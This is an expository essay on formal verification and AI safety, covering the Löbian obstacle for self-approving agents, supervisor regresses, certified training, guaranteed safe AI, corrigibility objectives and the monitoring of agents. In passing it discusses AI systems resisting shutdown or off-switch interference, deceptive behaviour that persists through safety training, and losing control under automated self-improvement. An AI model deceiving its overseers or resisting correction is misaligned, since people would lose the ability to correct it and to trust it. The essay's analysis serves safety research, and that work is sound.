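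A builder can also choose Φ so that it replaces the current system only if the proposed successor comes with a proof of safety that a fixed, sound checker accepts, and otherwise keeps the current system. If the first system is safe, so is every later one. The builder doesn't have to decide the safety of arbitrary programs.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricted operators can avoid the theorem by giving up some self-improvement, but argues that requiring a new proof at each step still gives no general guarantee of correctness. A sound checker does give that guarantee, but it can't guarantee progress, because a better successor may be safe without having a proof that the checker can handle. The current system also has to wait for the check to finish, because otherwise, as Gumbau Mezquita points out, an unchecked successor is already acting during the check.

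### The Löbian obstacle

People make the argument about the fixed checker from outside the system. Another difficulty arises if an AI has to approve its own successor and the successor will use the same kind of proof to decide what to do.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this case. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose agent A₀ acts only if a theory T proves that the action is safe. T consists of the axioms of arithmetic and a description of the agent's surroundings. A₀ considers building A₁, which would follow the same rule with the same theory.

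1. To build A₁, A₀ needs a proof in T that every action A₁ takes will be safe.
2. A₀ can't list these actions in advance, because A₁ will meet new situations and may be better at finding plans. A₀ knows only that A₁ will take an action b if T proves that b is safe.
3. A₀ therefore needs to prove in T, for every action b, that **if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.**
4. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T can prove a statement of the form "if T proves S, then S" only if T already proves S.
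5. A₀ can therefore complete step 3 only for actions that T already proves safe. If T could prove step 3 for every b, it would prove that every action is safe, including the deletion of all the company's files.

A₀ has to reject A₁, even though A₁ follows exactly the same rule as A₀ and is just as reliable.

The proof of Löb's theorem is short. It starts from the assumption that T proves □S → S, where □S means "T proves S". By a standard construction, there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → S.

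1. If T proves L, it also proves □L → S. It can confirm its own proof of L, so it proves □L too, and therefore S. T can formalise this reasoning, so it proves □L → □S.
2. Combining this with □S → S gives □L → S.
3. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. T therefore proves □L and, by step 2, S.

If S is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

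Requiring a proof of safety for every self-modification produces the Löbian obstacle, because the agent then cannot approve successors that reason as it does. This differs from the familiar problem that some safe modifications have no proof, since it rules out a whole class of very ordinary successors. Limited memory doesn't remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for agents that can write only proofs of limited length.

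### Ways around the obstacle

One solution is to give each generation a weaker theory. The theories are built up from a base theory T₀: T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ is T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can then approve a successor that uses T₉. After ten replacements, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve any successor of this kind. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, although people would normally want successors to reason at least as well.

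A second option is to let the agent accept any successor that keeps the same decision rule and proof checker, without proving that T is sound. A program can confirm that both are unchanged by comparing code, and successors can still become better at finding proofs. People who believe that T is sound can justify the whole chain with one proof that uses this belief as an extra axiom. However, no agent in the chain can improve its basic logic.

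Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but considered them only a partial answer. They called their extension to agents that reason with probabilities very crude.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason probabilistically. Such an agent doesn't need to prove that all its successor's conclusions are true. It can expect about 99% of the statements to which the successor gives a 99% probability to be true. Demski and colleagues sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties from one generation to the next. However, an agent that approves a successor because it expects good results has not shown that the successor is safe on every input.

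The Löbian obstacle would matter for a plan to make self-improving AI safe by having each system prove the next one safe. It doesn't apply directly to language models, because they don't choose their actions by proving them safe.

### Supervisors for supervisors

Developers could instead have a second AI supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no such chain can give an unconditional guarantee. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks observes only part of that system's behaviour, and some modification will cause harm in the part it does not observe. If the supervisor is strong enough to observe everything, it is itself a general, self-modifying AI, so nobody can certify that it will remain reliable. Adding another supervisor does not help, because the one at the top always lacks a certificate.

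Both halves of this argument depend on avoidable assumptions. The proof about weak supervisors covers only those that judge a system by its outputs on a limited set of inputs. A proof checker instead checks a proof about the system's code, and can be far simpler than the system. The argument about strong supervisors assumes that they modify themselves, but a developer can keep a supervisor fixed. The regress can then end with a small checker that people verify by reading. The core of HOL Light, a proof assistant, is only a few hundred lines long.

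The regress is a more serious problem for properties that nobody can state formally. To judge whether advice is honest, developers have to rely on people or trained models, as in debate. A trained judge is about as hard to verify as the model it judges. Using several judges reduces the risk only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 10% of violations independently, all three miss one violation in 1,000, but if they miss the same violations, all three miss 10%.

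### Training as a successor procedure

For today's models, the successor procedure G is training. It consists of the data, an objective that scores the model's outputs, and an optimiser that adjusts the weights to improve the score. The variable r includes the random initial weights and the order of the data. Even with the same code, different values of r give different models, which may behave differently on inputs the training data did not cover.

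A developer who trains only one model can ignore the others that G might have produced and check that model directly. A guarantee about G is useful when the developer wants to predict, before training a model, whether it will be safe, or when G will run many times without a full check of each result.

Such a guarantee would be much harder to prove in practice, even though the complexity class is the same. Training a network with a trillion weights on ten trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations if every weight is used for every token. Running the finished network takes about 2 × 10¹² operations per token. A verifier for G would have to analyze a computation 30 trillion times as long, and do so for every possible r.

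Gumbau Mezquita's theorem does not apply directly to training. Its second condition requires systems with the same behaviour to have successors with the same behaviour, but the result of further training depends on the weights. Two networks can give the same output for every input and still respond differently to the same training step. For example, they might differ only in the incoming weights of a ReLU unit that stays off for every input in both networks. Once training changes the earlier layers, the unit may switch on in one network and stay off in the other.

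Ordinary training looks for weights that score well on a sample of inputs, so it does not solve the Σ2P problem of finding a capable design that is safe on every input. Adversarial training comes closer, because it repeatedly searches for inputs on which the current model fails and then trains the model on them. The same loop found a safe speed for the delivery robot. But the search can miss failures, and fixing one failure can create another.

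Training can also use the current model to judge its successor. In iterated amplification, which Christiano proposed, copies of the current model help evaluate answers to harder tasks, and the results guide the next update. In the discussion of the toy model, Dai asked how anyone would know that an update did not make the model a worse judge. Christiano answered that training would reward both doing the task and making the judgements needed to evaluate it, for instance with half the weight on each. The model might still sometimes get worse at judging, and the judgements it has to make would change as training progressed. This method avoids the Löbian obstacle because it does not require a proof that the successor can be trusted, but it also does not guarantee that the next model is a reliable judge.

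Small risks also add up over many generations. If each successor has an independent 99% chance of preserving safety, the chance that 50 in a row do so is about 61%. To keep the total risk of a billion self-modifications below 1%, the average risk of each must be below about one in 100 billion. Showing this by testing would take hundreds of billions of trials. The real risk is lower than this calculation suggests if people can find and correct a failure before it spreads, but higher if an unsafe system makes later failures harder to find. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described how this could happen if AI fully automates its own improvement, with rare cases of misalignment "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

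### How much of the procedure is already AI

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), building a frontier model takes engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, as well as research. AI now does a growing part of both. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

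IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages from July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

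The figure is rough because Claude both did the work and rated its own share of it. Outsiders have difficulty checking the figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on non-public evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

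A successor procedure that includes Claude is harder to analyse than a fixed training program because its description includes a trained model. If that model has a hidden flaw, it might pass the flaw on through the data or code it writes. This weakens any argument that a new model is safe because of how developers produced it, such as the analysis of training in Anthropic's risk report. A direct check of the new model D avoids this weakness if the check doesn't rely on the old model, because "for every x, safe(D, x)" is a statement about D alone.

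Anthropic also monitors the agents that do this work. IT之家 reports that an automated system blocked about one in 47,000 agent decisions in August, out of more than a billion. A second system examines completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. About 50 of those go to human reviewers.

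## Does designing for verification from the outset avoid the difficulty?

The hardness results apply to verifiers that must handle every system in some large class. A builder needs only one system and can choose which one. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program adds two whole numbers correctly. For instance, given inputs *a* and *b*, a program might run some other program *T* for *a* steps, then return *a* + *b* if *T* is still running and *a* + *b* − 1 if *T* has stopped. It always adds correctly only if *T* runs forever. But engineers can easily build a calculator that provably adds correctly, because they can choose a design that doesn't depend on whether some other program stops.

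The argument for designing first applies the same reasoning to AI, holding that developers who build a system together with a proof of its safety never face the general problem. CSER gave a similar reply to the theorem about containing superintelligence, and one proposal of this kind is to build machines that always halt. How widely the argument applies depends on whether capable systems with such proofs exist and what resources it takes to build them.

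### Software with proofs

The standard example of designing for verification is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor) that researchers verified in 2009. Its developers designed it with the proof in mind, keeping it small, mostly avoiding concurrency inside the kernel, and leaving out features of C that make proofs difficult. The kernel has fewer than 10,000 lines of C. The proof that this code meets a formal specification still took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

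AI has made such proofs much less work to produce. Kleppmann explains in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small, trusted proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one person using a group of AI agents to build a whole system in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, with some degree of verification at every layer. That person, a specialist in formal methods, doesn't claim that others could do the same.

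AI has also made it easier to verify software that already exists. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported machine-checked proofs, produced with the company Theorem, of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test calls part of a library and fails if the program crashes. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and proved that the programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

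The proofs cover 239 tests and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts their total length at about 180 million lines, 900 times that of the seL4 proof. A typical program with 18,000 machine instructions needed a proof of about 600,000 lines.

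At least some of these proofs concern finished code, which counts against a sharp division between designing for verification and checking later. EconoTimes mentions proofs for programs that needed no changes, and the method works on compiled programs, so nobody has to rewrite them in a special language. Other programs fall between the two, because Claude found hundreds of bugs and patched the code before proving it correct. Anthropic could not prove some programs safe.

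The guarantee applies only to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. It doesn't cover faulty hardware or any part of a library that the tests don't call. A library can also give wrong results without crashing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for a complete program on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers.

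The libraries were easier to verify than a trained network of similar size would be. Their existing tests supplied most of the specification. The programmers also had reason to think their code would not crash, and a proof could often make that reason explicit, whereas nobody chose a language model's weights for reasons that a proof could spell out.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec*, from their experience at a verification company, that writing the specification becomes a larger share of the work as proofs become easier to produce. Anthropic's project also produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. The proof could not show that the description was right, so the researchers also ran 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases,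 and the differences were known edge cases.

### Networks that are easy to check by construction

A builder can restrict the kind of model so that a behavioural property that is normally hard to verify follows from a simple design property. Checking whether a ReLU network is monotonic is coNP-complete in general. But if none of the network's weights is negative, raising an input can never lower the output, and a program can confirm that the weights meet this condition by reading each one once. However, a ReLU network restricted in this way can only represent convex functions, so it cannot represent a credit risk that rises quickly with debt at first and then levels off.

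Another restriction limits how much the outputs can change. Suppose no layer ever moves two points further apart. Changing the input by a distance d then moves the list of output scores by at most d, which changes the gap between any two scores by at most √2 × d. If a classifier's top score leads by m, every input closer than

**m/√2**

gets the same class. A single run of the network is enough to calculate this distance. However, such a network cannot react sharply to a small but important detail, and it is usually less accurate than an unrestricted one.

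Decision trees are even easier to verify, because a verifier can check the leaves one at a time. But engineers often get better accuracy by combining the predictions of hundreds of trees, and Alex Kantchelian, Doug Tygar and Anthony Joseph proved in 2016 that finding a counterexample for such a combination is NP-hard. For language, nobody has found a model that is both as capable as a transformer and easy to verify.

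### Training for verifiability

Developers can also keep an ordinary ReLU network and train it so that a fast verifier succeeds. For example, the small network from the section on verifiers computed max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) and had a true maximum of 2. Interval bound propagation gave an upper limit of 4, so proving that the output stays below 2.5 took three cases. A network that computes 2 max(0, x₁) also has a maximum of 2, and interval bound propagation finds that limit exactly in one pass.

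But the two networks give different outputs on half of all inputs, those where x₂ is further from zero than x₁. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. If users need the first network's outputs, the second network is easier to verify but less accurate.

Certified training makes this trade automatically. It puts a box around each training example, calculates limits on the outputs with a method such as interval bound propagation, and adjusts the weights to improve the worst output within those limits. This favours networks whose calculated limits are tight.

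The loss of accuracy can be large. In 2023, Alessandro De Palma and colleagues reported some of the best results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When each colour value could change by up to 2/255 of its range, their network classified about 80% of unaltered images correctly and was provably correct under every such change for about 63%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to about 53% and 35%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of these images correctly, but usually with no useful guarantee. Progress has also been slow, since Sven Gowal and colleagues had already reached a provable accuracy of about 32% for the larger changes in 2018.

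A milder method leaves some work to the verifier. Kai Xiao and colleagues trained networks to have many zero weights and few ReLU units that can switch on or off as the input varies within the box. In their 2018 experiments, the zero weights alone made some infeasible checks feasible, and reducing the number of switching units made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

These methods reduce the computation needed to prove robustness, but they don't help with properties that nobody can express as a range for each input and limits on the outputs.

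### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a broader framework in 2024, called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world
- **Safety specification:** a precise statement of which effects are acceptable
- **Verifier:** a procedure that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit

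For example, suppose a delivery robot can detect stationary obstacles five metres ahead and has to stop before hitting them. In the world model, braking reduces its speed by at least 2 metres per second every second. From a speed of v metres per second, the robot stops within v²/4 metres, so at 4 metres per second it stops within 4 metres. The developer can let a neural network choose the speed and add a few lines of code that cap it at 4 metres per second. The proof relies only on the cap and the world model, so nobody has to analyse the network. The drawback is that the robot never goes faster, even where it safely could.

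If ice halves the braking force, the robot needs 8 metres to stop and hits the obstacle, even though the proof contains no error. Großmann therefore objects that the framework needs an accurate world model, which is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. Some relevant facts may not exist yet. For example, an AI system might help a company optimise a protein interaction for a drug, which is harmless until a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction.

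Other critics point out that existing proofs cover software, not its physical effects. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. Proving that a DNA synthesiser never makes anything harmful would be far harder, because one would have to predict what any sequence does in a human body, which has 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

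Defenders answer that most of the proposals are narrower. A synthesiser could come with a proof that it refuses to make certain known pathogens, or an AI chip with a proof that it stops working after a set time. Neither proof requires simulating the human body. This is a good answer for properties that designers can state in terms of the machine itself. But a list of known pathogens leaves out new ones, which a capable AI might help someone design.

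A correct safety proof applies to a deployed system only if that system matches the one that was verified. To check this for a synthesiser, the recipient of the proof would have to compare the machine's circuits with the design. A person using a chatbot over the internet cannot see which model is running. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) therefore includes the match between the verified model and the implemented system among the factors that determine how good a formal proof is as evidence.

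Critics also expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with world models. The 123 libraries support the prediction about proofs. They provide little evidence about world models, because people design a processor's instruction set and write down its definition, but they have to discover how a virus affects a body.

### Objectives in order of priority

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) designs the system's objective instead of its architecture. A corrigible system accepts correction. It shuts down when asked, doesn't interfere with its off switch, builds only successors that do the same, and otherwise does its job. One reason to target corrigibility is that it involves only a small set of values. Nayebi's *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* summarises a proof that people and AI systems must exchange more information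 to reach agreement as the number of values grows, even if they have unlimited computing power.

At each step in the model, the agent can act immediately, propose an action and wait for approval, or shut itself down. It receives five scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. It maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a safety violation.

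Suppose the weights are 20, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the scores lie between −1 and 1. Acting without approval changes the deference score from 1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 40 points. The other four scores can raise it by at most 7 + 12 + 5 + 2 = 26 points, because the two safety scores weighted 7 and 5 only range from −1 to 0. An agent that maximises the total therefore always waits for approval. Nayebi proves that with suitable weights, an optimal agent in the one-step version also tells the truth and leaves the off switch working.

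A further theorem covers agents that run for T steps, learn the scores imperfectly and plan imperfectly. Nayebi emphasises that the bound on the probability of a violation grows only in proportion to the errors. But the bound also contains the factor

**1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹,**

where γ is the discount factor. A violation late in the run barely lowers the discounted total, so an agent can commit one and still be nearly optimal.

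The theorem's conditions are also very restrictive. They require every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so the conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/9. With γ = 0.1, the factor is 111 for three steps and about 1.1 billion for ten, so the bound is useful only for very short runs or extremely small errors.

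The learned scores must also be close to the correct ones for every possible history, and therefore for every input to a trained network. A low average error on test data would not establish this, though Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning task of covering enough data.

A commenter on Nayebi's summary doubts that agents that plan ahead can rank objectives in this way. Under uncertainty, almost any action slightly changes the expected score on the top objective, so the agent would never consider the lower ones. Nayebi answers that the four safety scores depend only on the current step, not on predictions about the future. The commenter accepts this but notes that someone still has to train an AI to consider only the current step when it uses these scores. The theorems assume such an agent and don't show how to train one.

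### Checking a fixed number of steps

Nayebi also considers an agent that an attacker has modified. Whether an arbitrary agent of this kind will ever violate corrigibility is undecidable, by the usual reduction from the halting problem. Nayebi therefore proposes a "decidable island", in which the verifier covers only a fixed number of steps, and states that safety can then be decided in randomised polynomial time. The verifier could check this without seeing the weights or any user data.

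As stated, this result is too strong, because it requires the probability of a violation to be exactly zero. An agent could encode SAT by disabling its off switch whenever random true-or-false values satisfy a formula. The probability of a violation is then zero exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so a fast randomised procedure for checking this would put all of NP in BPP, which is usually assumed to be false.

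A weaker check is feasible, since a verifier can run the agent many times for the fixed number of steps and apply the 3/n limit from random testing. Nayebi recommends repeating short checks throughout deployment. Each check must start from the agent's current situation, because a check from the original starting point would miss what the agent has since learned or stored.

### Systems that nobody designed

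The developers of seL4 wrote every line of it, so they could leave out anything that made the proof difficult. A developer cannot simply write a different internal mechanism into a language model, because nobody designs the model's weights by hand.

Großmann argues that training does not guarantee a system that is aligned by construction. The usual methods favour outputs that human raters or a reward model score highly, or that follow a list of written principles. These criteria are imperfect substitutes for what developers want, and training applies them to a limited number of examples. Großmann cites experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023), in which optimising a substitute more strongly first improved true performance and then reduced it. In experiments by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), deceptive behaviour persisted through several kinds of safety training.

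This is a strong argument against treating ordinary training as proof. It is weaker against certified training, which produces networks that come with a proof whenever the computed bounds are tight enough. The remaining risk is that φ is a poor substitute for what people want, which no proof can rule out.

Developers can also use an unverified model to write programs that can be verified. In Anthropic's project, a model that nobody has proved safe wrote a Python interpreter that comes with a proof. The same approach could produce controllers, access rules and other programs with formal specifications. It does not replace the model for tasks that need the model's own judgement, such as giving advice or doing research, because nobody knows how to write a conventional program that does them as well.

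Großmann also argues that alignment does not carry over from individual systems to groups. This applies to designed systems too. If each agent provably uses at most 1% of a shared disk, 200 agents can still fill it. A designer can prevent this by writing a specification for the whole group, but must first anticipate how the agents will interact.

### What the hardness results imply about design

The hardness results show that no fast method can check every system. They do not show that some system is both capable and verifiable, or that developers can find one with an acceptable amount of resources. An argument for designing for verification instead has to establish both claims.

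A redesign can help when a simple behaviour has a complicated implementation, as with the program that adds two numbers unless T halts, but not when the behaviour users need is itself hard to verify. Suppose a chip has to compute SHA-256, a standard function that turns data into a 256-bit fingerprint, and φ requires that no 256-bit input gives a fingerprint of all zeros. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, the chance that φ holds is about 1/e, or 37%, and nobody knows a feasible way to check whether it does. Every chip that computes SHA-256 correctly gives the same outputs, so either all of them satisfy φ or none does.

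Most tasks leave the developer more freedom. A question can be answered in many acceptable ways, and the developer could choose answers that are easier to prove safe. It is unknown how much capability a general-purpose model would lose as a result.

Verifiable networks always exist if their size is unlimited. Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved that for any continuous function on a box, there is a ReLU network that approximates it as closely as one likes and for which interval bound propagation gives nearly exact limits on the outputs. But the network may be enormous. In 2022, Zi Wang and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can construct such networks in general, even from a network that is already robust. Finding a design that is both safe and capable is also a Σ2P problem in the worst case.

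These worst-case results don't settle particular cases, so a developer has to compare the drawbacks of the two approaches and what each can prove about the system in question. The loss from a restricted design may be small for a collision-avoidance controller with five inputs. But nobody has a verifiable design for a language model to compare with existing ones.

### Limiting risk without a complete proof

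Several researchers conclude that developers should combine safeguards instead of relying on a proof about the whole system. Nayebi lists three options for when absolute verification is impossible: restricting the class of agents, accepting statistical guarantees, and relying on layers of incentives, detection and response. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict the class of agents, and so favours the other two.

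Großmann wants to prioritize continuous risk management over one-time certification. Developers and institutions would monitor the effects of AI systems, reassess which uses need restricting, and keep the people who deploy a system accountable for what it does. This could catch harms that nobody had specified in advance, but it works only if people notice a problem while they can still correct it.

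Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes physical limits that hold whatever the software does. A fuse, for example, cuts the current to a machine even if an attacker has replaced all of its code. Such a limit avoids the complexity of the software, but it works only against harms that depend on a physical quantity such as force, speed or power, so it does not restrict what a chatbot writes.

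Proofs already work alongside other safeguards in agents built on language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 38 studies and finds that monitoring agents as they run is the most mature method and the only one with demonstrated use in deployed products. The guarantees from monitoring cover one or a few steps at a time. The survey found no approach that was sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the intended meaning while keeping the agent useful. Tools that translate rules from ordinary language into formal ones usually got the syntax right but often got the meaning wrong, so a valid proof could give false assurance.

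Blocking bad actions may not be enough either. In one surveyed study of agents handling customer transactions, a monitor intercepted most of the individually unsafe actions, but this did not reliably lead the agents to complete their tasks safely. For example, a monitor can stop an agent from issuing the wrong refund without getting it to issue the correct one.
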